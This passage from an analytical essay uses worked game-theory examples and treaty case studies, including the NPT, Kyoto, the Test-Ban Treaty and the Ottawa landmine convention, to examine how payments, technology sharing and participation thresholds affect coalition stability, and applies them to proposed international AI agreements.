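| 5 | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| 7 | 77 | 126 | 49 |
| 10 | 200 | 270 | 70 |

From five members upwards, the shortfall is 7 per member, the gain from leaving, and moving money among the members cannot fill it.

Payments work much better when one actor cares far more about restraint than another. Suppose B's restraint costs B 10, benefits B by 3 and benefits A by 30. B won't hold back unpaid, because it would lose 7. Any payment from A to B between 7 and 30 leaves both better off, with a total gain of 23. Neither gains by breaking the deal, because B would resume development if A stopped paying, and A would stop paying if B resumed.

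The result depends on A being a single actor. Suppose the benefit of 30 is split equally among ten actors, so that each gets 3. If only two are willing to cover B's 7, each must pay 3.5, which is more than it gains. Three can cover it by paying about 2.33 each, but the seven that pay nothing do better than those three, so actors now have a reason to free-ride on payments instead of on restraint.

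Money from outside the group can also help. A donor that gave each of the ten actors 7 for holding back would spend 70, and all of them would be willing to join. If the donor instead let the stable coalition of four form and paid only the six holdouts, it would spend 42, but each holdout would end up with 27 and each original member with 20. Actors that expected this would all want to be holdouts.

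Rewarding actors for stopping a programme can encourage others to start one, or pretend to, so that they can be rewarded for giving it up. This tactic is also dangerous for the actor that uses it. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, criticises Iran's "nuclear bluffing". Iran boasted that it had everything it needed for a bomb, then asked the world to believe that it would never build one. Members can discourage such threats by rewarding every actor that refrains, including those that never had a programme, but this is the expensive policy that Verdier's cartel tried to avoid.

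Climate models suggest that the shortfall is an obstacle even when countries differ. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues (2013), in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, found that only the grand coalition would want to keep greenhouse gases below 550 parts per million, and only under some assumptions. No set of payments could stabilise that coalition. Some smaller coalitions could be stable with a target of 600 parts per million, but they collapsed if they aimed lower.

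Whether payments can keep everyone in depends on whether leavers expect the others to stop cooperating. *Climate Coalitions*, which compares the two traditions in a single climate model, finds that with payments of a specific form the grand coalition is in the core but still isn't internally stable. *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink, 2008) shows that the best payment rule for a single agreement is no longer the best when countries renegotiate. A country that leaves today may hope for a better offer in the next round, which raises the payment it needs to stay.

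### Sharing technology with a laggard

Unlike money, knowledge stays with the giver after it is shared, so sharing it can add to the members' total instead of just moving it around. If membership in the ten-actor example also gave each actor a technology worth 7 that outsiders could not get, the total would rise to 270 and cover all the claims. But a member that left would still know what it had been taught. If the knowledge it kept were worth 2, each claim would rise to 29, and the technology would have to be worth 9 to each member.

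*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between a leader and a laggard in which new technologies can harm both. They can make a deal in which the laggard gives up one line of technology and the leader shares discoveries in other areas in return. No outside authority enforces the deal. When the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

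An invented example shows why. Winning the race is worth 100. If the laggard races, its research also brings it 5 from everyday uses, after costs. If it accepts the leader's civilian technology instead, it gets 35. The leader loses 25 by sharing, mostly in commercial advantage. If the laggard races, the leader loses 10 from accidents at the laggard's laboratories and may also lose the prize.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard gets by racing | Laggard gets from the deal | Leader loses in a race | Leader loses by sharing | Result |
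|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 35 | 20 | 25 | The leader won't share |
| 20% | 25 | 35 | 30 | 25 | Deal |
| 40% | 45 | 35 | 50 | 25 | The laggard won't stop |

The leader and the laggard both accept the deal if the laggard's chance of winning is between 15 and 30 percent. If the chance is lower, the leader isn't worried enough to pay, and if it is higher, the laggard would rather try to win. A smaller prize doesn't necessarily make a deal more likely. If winning were worth only 20, the leader would lose at most 20 in a race against an equal rival, so it wouldn't pay 25 to prevent the race.

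If the leader offered less technology to a laggard that is far behind, the deal might suit both at first. But the laggard would fall further behind every year, and the leader would have less and less reason to keep its side.

Cash payments have the same weakness. If the leader keeps doing research while the laggard accepts payments instead, the gap between them grows. Eventually the laggard can no longer seriously challenge the leader, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will want to resume racing before that point. The leader will expect that and stop paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse before it begins. According to Stafford and Trager, sharing technology can work where a promise of payment isn't credible, because the laggard can still threaten to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

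They also show that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. In the middle row of the table, the deal is worth 10 more to the laggard than a race. If a secret programme would cost the laggard 4 and give it a 10 percent chance of the prize, for a net gain of 6, inspectors need a 60 percent chance of finding it to deter it. If secrecy forces the programme to be so small that its chance of success is 3 percent, it isn't worth 4 even without inspections. The laggard may not know what the leader has discovered, but a fixed schedule of releases would at least let it check whether each one arrives.

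The leader has more reason to keep its promises if the laggard can race again, but that ability also leaves the danger in place. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the system of sharing peaceful nuclear technology has done more harm than good. Even technology with no direct military use frees resources that a state can spend on arms. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, study the direct and indirect effects of dual-use technology in a model where a leader and a laggard choose between "guns" and "butter".

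Leaders can reduce this risk by sharing things that need constant renewal. A state that breaks the agreement loses its supply of reactor fuel from abroad, but it keeps any skill it has learned in enriching uranium.

### The bargain in the NPT

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, all parties promise to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology through "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

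The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* recounts that many of the states that gave up the weapons called the treaty unfair and discriminatory and complained that it gave them too little security. Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed". Argentina nevertheless joined in 1995, after it and Brazil had abandoned their military rivalry and begun to inspect each other's nuclear plants. The treaty's rewards had been available for 25 years by then, and the main change was that Brazil had become less of a threat.

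Under the stability test, most members' claims were small, because they had no weapons programme to give up and gained from their neighbours' restraint. Access to civilian technology could persuade some of them to join, but at first it was a weak reward, since suppliers also sold reactors to states outside the treaty. Until 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make sales generally conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities.

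States with dangerous rivals needed protection more than they needed reactors. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked a non-nuclear party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty with nuclear weapons. Each of the three could veto such action, so the promise gave little protection to a state that feared one of them.

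American alliances offered more. West Germany and Japan could both have built nuclear weapons, but the United States had promised to defend them and backed the promise with troops on their soil, and both ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1970s. American protection also gave the United States leverage. In 1988 it pressed Taiwan, which depended on American arms and support, to shut down a secret nuclear weapons programme, and Taiwan did.

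Such an alliance resembles the technology-sharing pact, since each side can respond if the other breaks its promise. The protector can withdraw its troops if the ally starts building a bomb, and an ally with advanced industry can start building one if it stops trusting the protector. The protector's guarantee therefore has to stay believable for decades. Grossi warns in The Economist that if more countries pursue nuclear weapons, "a good number of countries" will follow.

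### Did the treaty reduce proliferation?

Members of the NPT have seldom sought nuclear weapons, but this doesn't prove that the treaty restrained them. States that don't want weapons are the most willing to promise not to build them. Researchers call this the selection problem.

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 want nuclear weapons. Ten of those 20 join the treaty, as do 78 of the other 80. Half of the states that want weapons start a programme, among members and non-members alike. The treaty has no effect, yet 5 of the 88 members (6 percent) start a programme, compared with 5 of the 12 non-members (42 percent).

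In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the NPT with non-members and tried to adjust for how willing each government was to bind itself, which they estimated from its commitments to other treaties. After this adjustment, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But a government's record on other treaties may not show whether it wants a bomb. It may readily sign treaties on trade and human rights and still want one, or avoid treaties in general and have no interest in one.

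Fuhrmann and Lupu also listed 13 earlier statistical studies. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, 6 of them linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other 7 had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Statistics may not be able to settle the question, because there are few cases and, now that almost every state belongs to the treaty, hardly any outsiders left for comparison.

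Another CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, describes how the treaty might have worked by giving states information about one another's behaviour and abilities, which makes cheating riskier, and by affecting politics within member states. The article adds that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

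This evidence makes it likely that the treaty helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of inspections, alliances and threats, because a state like South Korea experienced all of them at once.

### When a promise outlives its purpose

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Russia kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors. The United States would help pay for the dismantling. The first 200 warheads and the first 100 tonnes of fuel were due within the same ten months, so neither side had to trust the other for long. The last warheads left in 1996.

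In the other part of the deal, the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to defend it, and American negotiators deliberately spoke of "assurances" rather than "guarantees". If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three countries would go to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain did not fight, but they imposed sanctions and, especially after 2022, sent Ukraine large deliveries of weapons.

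Ukraine might not have been able to keep a working arsenal, because it would have had to take control of the warheads from Russia, build plants to maintain them and accept isolation from the countries whose money it needed. The case is therefore stronger evidence about promises than about what Ukraine gave up. The exchange of fuel for warheads went through because each delivery depended on the other, but the promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to last after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

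Broken promises also weaken later offers. Suppose a state would give up a weapon it values at 10 for immediate help worth 3 and a promise worth 12 if kept. It accepts if it thinks the promise has at least a 58 percent chance of being kept. If earlier broken promises lower its estimate to 40 percent, the immediate help has to be worth 5.2. North Korean officials have repeatedly cited Libya, whose leader gave up his weapons programme in 2003 and fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support.

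A coalition can limit the problem by exchanging small steps, as with the fuel, or by giving the recipient something at the start. If it is offering protection, troops stationed in the country are harder to withdraw quietly than a written assurance. A state that doubts such promises may prefer an agreement that doesn't require it to give up everything, though this leaves more of the danger in place.

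### Playing joiners against one another

The offers described so far are meant to leave the recipient better off. The member making an offer can sometimes gain more by setting recipients against each other.

Suppose a leader wants B and C to join its bloc. If both stay out, each gets 10. If one joins, the bloc harms the other, which is left with 4. A joiner gets only what the leader pays it. (An actor that breaks even joins.)

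| What the leader can do | Pays B | Pays C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince each that the other will join | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Make different public offers | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Make only equal offers, and convince neither | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The middle row is a divide-and-conquer offer. B accepts 10 whatever C does. C knows this, and would get only 4 by staying out, so it settles for 4. The two could have kept a total of 20 by both refusing. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when the party making the offers is barred from coordinating the others or from treating them differently. The effects of these restrictions depend on whether an actor becomes more or less eager to join as others do. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Lester Chan) works out the best offers for a large class of such cases. The first actor in a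 ranking gets an offer it should accept whatever the others do, and each later actor accepts because it can count on those before it to join.

Such a bloc may form even if it does more harm than good. If the leader values the bloc at 16, it pays 14 and gains 2, while C loses 6. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) traces this kind of waste to how public contracts affect what others get if they refuse.

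The method also depends on the offers being public. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise if offers are secret and an actor that receives a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. In the example, if B already expected C to join, the leader could secretly cut B's payment from 10 to 4 and B would still accept. C would therefore have no reason to believe that B had been offered 10.

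None of this reduces the payment of 7 that each recruit to a working coalition needs in the ten-actor example, where outsiders gain when others join. Divide and conquer suits a bloc that excludes outsiders from something valuable, but the states it recruits cheaply may be the first to look for a way to leave.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes what leading AI states could share with others: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. These states could make access depend on taking part in international safety efforts, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its military use.

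The options differ in how well they would hold an agreement together:

| Benefit | Can the giver take it back? | Does it help the recipient race? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Not easily, once delivered | Yes |
| A model to download | No | To some extent, since the recipient can modify it |
| Use of a model on the giver's computers | Yes, at once | Less |
| Yearly payments | Yes, by stopping them | Indirectly, since money can buy chips |
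| Shares in AI companies | With difficulty, though the giver's government could freeze them | Indirectly |

Benefits that the giver can withdraw at any time are the best tool for punishing cheats, but they are also the least reliable for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues point out that a state that counts on AI benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the leader withdraws them. Powerful states could also use this dependence to pressure recipients on unrelated matters.

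Sharing benefits could slow a race by making it less bad to lose. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that would otherwise race against a pausing leader stops if losing safely is worth about a third as much as winning. If it sees only an even chance that the leader will keep a promise to share, the promised share has to be worth about two thirds as much as winning. The record of foreign aid is not encouraging, as Dennis and colleagues report that only 5 of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

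They also warn that sharing the technology itself, rather than its profits, may bring a laggard close enough to think it can win. In the invented example above, a laggard with a 10 percent chance would take the deal if the leader offered it, but one whose chance had risen to 40 percent would not. Technology sharing therefore has to benefit the laggard without bringing it much closer to winning.

Ordinary access to AI models may be a weak reward for joining, because outsiders can often get it anyway. In early 2025, most of the world could use free, downloadable models close to the best available. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of an advanced paid model cost about $18 a month. That was 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, but prices were falling quickly. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access and would gain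 little from access to a model until someone built the infrastructure.

The main suppliers of these benefits are also rivals. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that competition between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A country that both want as a partner can ask for better terms than B or C could get from a single leader. But if each rival offers benefits only to states loyal to its own bloc, the result may be two coalitions that race each other, even if every other state has joined one.

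Pledges are easier to obtain before anyone knows who will win. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise, long before their profits reach a very high threshold, to donate part of whatever they earn above it. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but later planned to drop the cap to attract investment. Under another proposal, a public body would buy shares in AI companies now and distribute the dividends internationally. The recipients would then hold an asset instead of a promise, but they would still depend on the courts and governments of the countries where the companies are based.

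## Participation thresholds and the order of joining

A minimum participation clause keeps a treaty from binding anyone until a stated number or list of actors has joined. The clause changes how one actor's refusal affects everyone else, whereas penalties and payments change what that actor itself gets by joining or refusing.

Suppose the ten actors write a treaty that takes effect only when all ten have joined. Once nine have signed, the tenth gets 20 if it signs and 0 if it refuses. It can't get a free-rider's 27 by refusing, because the other nine then don't have to hold back. Signing early is also safe, because the treaty binds no one if another actor refuses. An actor therefore cannot lose by signing, and nobody has to pay it or threaten it with tariffs to make it join.

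### Would the others really give up?

The clause works only if the tenth actor believes that refusing to join would end the agreement. But the other nine would rather go ahead and get 17 each than give up, just as they would if a member left, so they have good reason to write a new treaty for nine.

| Members the clause requires | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | If one refuses and the rest go ahead, each of them gets |
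|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 17 |

The others would really stop only if the clause requires four members, and a coalition of four is stable without a clause. For farsighted actors, a clause that requires eight also has some force, because a coalition of seven would shrink to four. A clause that requires all ten has no force, because eight would stay together.

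The threat is more believable in a race, where the tenth actor could use the others' restraint to win. So a clause that names the strongest competitors may work better than one that only counts members.

The last actor to sign can also demand payment. Suppose it bargains with the other nine as a group, and the two sides split the gains from agreement equally. If the nine would go ahead alone, the tenth would get 27 without a deal and the nine would get 153 in total. A full agreement is worth 200, which leaves a gain of 20 to split, so the tenth ends up with 37 and the nine must pay it 17. If the nine cannot change the clause, neither side gets anything without a deal. The tenth can then claim half of the 200, which requires a payment of 80. An unbreakable clause therefore stops free-riding but makes signing last much more profitable.

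Russia was in this position with the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36 percent, rejected it in 2001. After that, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had produced 17 percent. Russia did not ratify it until 2004. That May, the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

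Brumme and Rübbelke (2023), in *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy*, also cite the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement as treaties with a threshold. Both reached it much faster, Montreal in about fifteen months and Paris in eleven. Paris lets each country choose its own target, so joining it required much less of a government than joining Kyoto.

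### Who sets the minimum

Governments choose the minimum themselves, and they disagree about what it should be. In the ten-actor example, an actor that expects to stay outside wants a minimum of nine members, which would give it a payoff of 27. An actor that doesn't know whether it will be inside or outside wants a minimum of ten, because its average payoff is twice the number of members.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models a treaty in three stages: countries agree on a minimum level of participation, decide whether to sign, and then choose their emissions. The countries accept a minimum even when some of them don't intend to sign, and the resulting agreement covers only some of them. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that when countries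 differ, requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but countries may settle for a lower minimum.

Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to the climate talks. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted low thresholds, so that a treaty could take effect without their signature.

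Almost every environmental treaty has a minimum participation rule, but researchers know little about how well such rules work, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). The paper tests the idea in experiments where players vote on the rule.

### Responding in proportion

Abandoning a treaty because of one refusal is a drastic response. Members can instead make conditional commitments, promises that depend on what the others do. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a rule called Linear Compensation for agreements whose members act again in every period. Each member starts with an agreed target. After a shortfall, its duty for the next period is

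target + factor × (its own shortfall − the average shortfall)

Suppose ten labs have each agreed to leave 50 percent of their chips idle, and one leaves only 40 percent idle. Its shortfall is 10 points, and the average shortfall is 1. With a factor of 1, its duty next year rises by the difference of 9 points to 59 percent, while each of the others has to leave only 49 percent idle, so the total required stays the same. If leaving all its chips idle would cost a lab 10 and benefit every lab, including itself, by 3, the lab that fell short gains 0.7 in the first year and loses 0.9 in the second.

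The other nine each save 0.1 in the second year, so they have no reason to let the cheat off. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, a country that fell short had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, and no other country's obligation went down. Heitzig and colleagues object that total cuts would then be larger than the members wanted, which would tempt them all to renegotiate.

The rule works less well against a lab that stops complying for good. If one lab left no chips idle year after year, the others' duties would fall by a tenth each year, to 45 percent, then 40.5 percent, and eventually almost to zero. This would slowly dissolve the treaty, and it has the same weakness. Heitzig and colleagues assume that no group of members wants to do more than its agreed share. But nine of the ten actors would want to, since each loses 10 by holding back and the nine together gain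 27 from it. They would probably keep holding back, and the tenth could expect them to.

The rule also requires that members can see one another's shortfalls and that there is a next period. A lab that used the extra chips to win the race would never have to make up for them.

### When the danger sets the threshold

Some agreements really are useless without the last actor. Suppose restraint prevents a catastrophe only if all ten actors hold back, in which case each gains 30 and gives up 10. If only nine hold back, they achieve nothing. The tenth again chooses between 20 and 0, but now the result doesn't depend on a threat that the others might not carry out. Barrett has shown that a treaty can sustain full cooperation when countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and avoiding it is worth enough to them.

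An actor no longer gains by free-riding, but it loses 10 for nothing if it holds back and another doesn't, so its decision depends on how much it trusts the others. It should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that all nine others will. If the others decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be about 89 percent reliable to reach that chance. The figure is 58 percent with three actors in total and 94 percent with twenty. A participation clause helps because nobody has to start until everyone has signed, but it doesn't prevent a member from cheating later.

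If nobody knows how many actors have to hold back, and every number from one to ten is equally likely, each additional actor that holds back reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 3 to each actor. These are the payoffs of the original ten-actor example, so uncertainty about the threshold alone brings free-riding back. If the actors can narrow the number down to eight, nine or ten, the tenth actor's restraint is worth a third of 30, or 10, to itself, which just covers its cost. With any wider range, the tenth actor would rather free-ride.

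### Testing thresholds with students

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this prediction on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

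Twenty groups knew that they needed 150 chips, or 15 per student, and eighteen of them reached the target. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. In ten of the twenty groups, the students didn't know exactly how much they would lose in a catastrophe, but this made no significant difference.

The other twenty groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. None of them avoided the catastrophe. They proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, about 166 chips compared with 150, but bought only about half as many chips.

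The reason is that one more chip did so little. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip reduced the risk by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the student who bought it. An expensive chip cost €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 that it paid back. It was worth buying only if the range was no wider than

15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, checked whether behaviour would change at this point. They report results for five ranges, each with ten groups of ten students.

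| Threshold | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping, so results were much worse once the range exceeded 15.8. Students also kept fewer promises as the range grew, which suggests that trust depends partly on whether the other players have a reason to be trustworthy.

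A warning during the game can help, but it has to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds. When players knew that they needed $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, 30 percent of groups contributed that much. Among groups that learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, 70 percent reached $120, but only 20 percent reached the $132 that would have made them completely safe. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, helped little. With ten groups for each version, the improvement from 30 to 70 percent was not statistically significant.

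The participants played for small sums and were all already part of the group, so the experiments don't test whether an outsider would join. Still, they give little reason to expect that fear of catastrophe alone will hold a coalition together. Nobody knows, with anything like the precision the students needed, how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. But Hurlstone and colleagues note that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

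Barrett and Dannenberg recommend giving countries other reasons to join once enough countries have joined. Trade restrictions can do this, and so can technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them. Barrett and Dannenberg credit such standards with the success of MARPOL, a treaty that limited the amount of oil that tankers release into the sea.

### The Test-Ban Treaty and its 44 states

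The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, an unusually demanding condition. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, these states have nuclear weapons or the potential to build them, and the negotiators drew up the list from IAEA data. Britain, Russia and China had insisted on a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel.

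India objected to the rule and refused to support the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without unanimous agreement, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by vote in September.

Thirty years later, the treaty has not taken effect. The CTBTO announced the 179th ratification in July 2026 (*Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026), but Tonga isn't one of the 44 states whose ratification is required.

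| Status | States on the list of 44 |
|---|---|
| Ratified | 35, including Britain and France |
| Ratified, then revoked | Russia, in 2023 |
| Signed but not ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel |
| Not signed | India, Pakistan and North Korea |

A list this long can fail even when most states are willing. If each of 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, and they decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10 percent. In fact their decisions are linked, which can make failure more likely. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China has not ratified it either. Russia revoked its ratification to match the American position, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The clause should make every state's decision matter, but with nine states missing, none of them can bring the treaty into force alone,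 and each can say that it is waiting for the others.

Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed the treaty, conducted all the confirmed tests since its adoption. More than 90 percent of the treaty's planned 337 monitoring facilities are running.

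The treaty is only part of the reason testing stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. France and China continued testing until 1996, so the treaty may have mattered more to them. All five had enough data from earlier tests to maintain their weapons without new explosions. They also had reason to expect that if one resumed testing, others would follow. The threat to test in response is easy to believe, unlike a threat to abandon a treaty that still benefits its members, because the responding state would gain something useful from its test.

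Waiting for all 44 has still done harm. Members cannot demand an inspection on another state's territory until the treaty takes effect. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and inspections might help settle the matter. In October 2025 he said that the United States would resume testing to keep up with them, and Russia threatened to do the same. At the end of August 2026, the United Nations was still warning the United States and Russia against resuming tests.

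If the treaty had required, say, any 60 ratifications, inspections would have been available among its members long ago. But the United States and China would probably still be outside, and Russia might never have ratified a treaty that bound it but not them.

### The Ottawa convention

The governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines chose to begin without the major powers. Any state could block an agreement in the usual disarmament bodies, so Canada led negotiations outside them. In 1997 the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protected South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

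The Ottawa convention bans using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 122 signatories on the first two days, December 3 and 4, 1997. It needed ratification by only 40 states, whichever they were, and took effect on March 1, 1999. By the start of 2026 it had 163 members, according to Sibnet's *Польша вышла из Оттавской конвенции по минам* (2026).

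None of the nine states missing from the Test-Ban Treaty belongs to the Ottawa convention. The landmine ban's low threshold let it start sooner, but it didn't bring in the states that had most reason to refuse. These states have also kept to the test ban, which isn't in force, much better than to the landmine ban, which is. Other states can detect a nuclear test from far away, and a power with a proven arsenal gains little from one. Armies still find mines useful and can lay them unseen, and Russia has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine.

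Even so, the landmine ban grew for more than two decades and inspired a 2008 convention against cluster munitions, as the mine-clearing charity MAG (2026) notes. Its founding members benefited from the start, because a government that stops laying mines spares its own people whether or not other countries do the same. As membership grew, using mines also became more embarrassing for countries outside the ban. The United States largely stopped using and exporting them without joining.

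### When one outsider drives members out

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then made keeping to the ban riskier for Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on February 20. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports the Polish government's argument that keeping to the ban while Russia ignored it created a dangerous military asymmetry. One Polish member of parliament argued that any war would bring mines to Polish soil, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian. Poland now plans to produce mines again and says it could mine its eastern border within 48 hours, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ* (2026), which cites Reuters.

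An invented example shows why these members left and most others didn't. Suppose membership is worth 2 to each state, and mines would be worth 40 to a state under attack. A state then does better to leave if it puts the chance of an attack above 5 percent. Portugal might put it at 0.1 percent and Estonia at 8 percent. Another hundred members elsewhere wouldn't change Estonia's decision to leave, because the danger comes from one state that the agreement doesn't bind.

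Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so exposure doesn't always lead a member to leave. But the pattern suggests that a small agreement can grow if members benefit from their own restraint and an outsider cannot easily exploit it. If an outsider can, the most exposed members will want to leave, however many others have joined. Exposure depends on geography in the case of landmines, but every member might be as exposed as Estonia if the winner of a race could use the technology against anyone. An agreement on such a technology would have to include the strongest competitors early, or protect its members in some other way until those competitors joined.

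The rules for leaving matter too. A member of the Ottawa convention has to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule is meant to keep the ban in place when armies most want to break it, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine did not leave in time. It says it has "suspended" the convention until the war ends, but Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the convention does not allow suspension.

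## AI agreements that start with the leading states

Several proposals for AI agreements begin with the states that have most of the chips and the leading developers, with others expected to join later. The proposals differ on whether China should be a founder.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts with the United States and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that depends on the few states that supply advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that pauses development only if audits find unacceptable risks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a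 coalition of democracies should first get ahead in AI and then offer terms to everyone else.

| Proposal | In at the start | Outside at the start | What is meant to move outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | United States and China | All other states | Supervised chips, help with costs, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers | States without approved AI regulation | Access to chips |
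| Conditional treaty | States that accept common audits | States that refuse them | A low initial burden |
| Coalition of democracies | United States and its allies | China and other rivals | A share of AI's benefits, and the coalition's military superiority |

### Two founders with a veto

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the alliance of the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The essay argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some powerful actors would risk anything for a chance at unlimited wealth and power. Members would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

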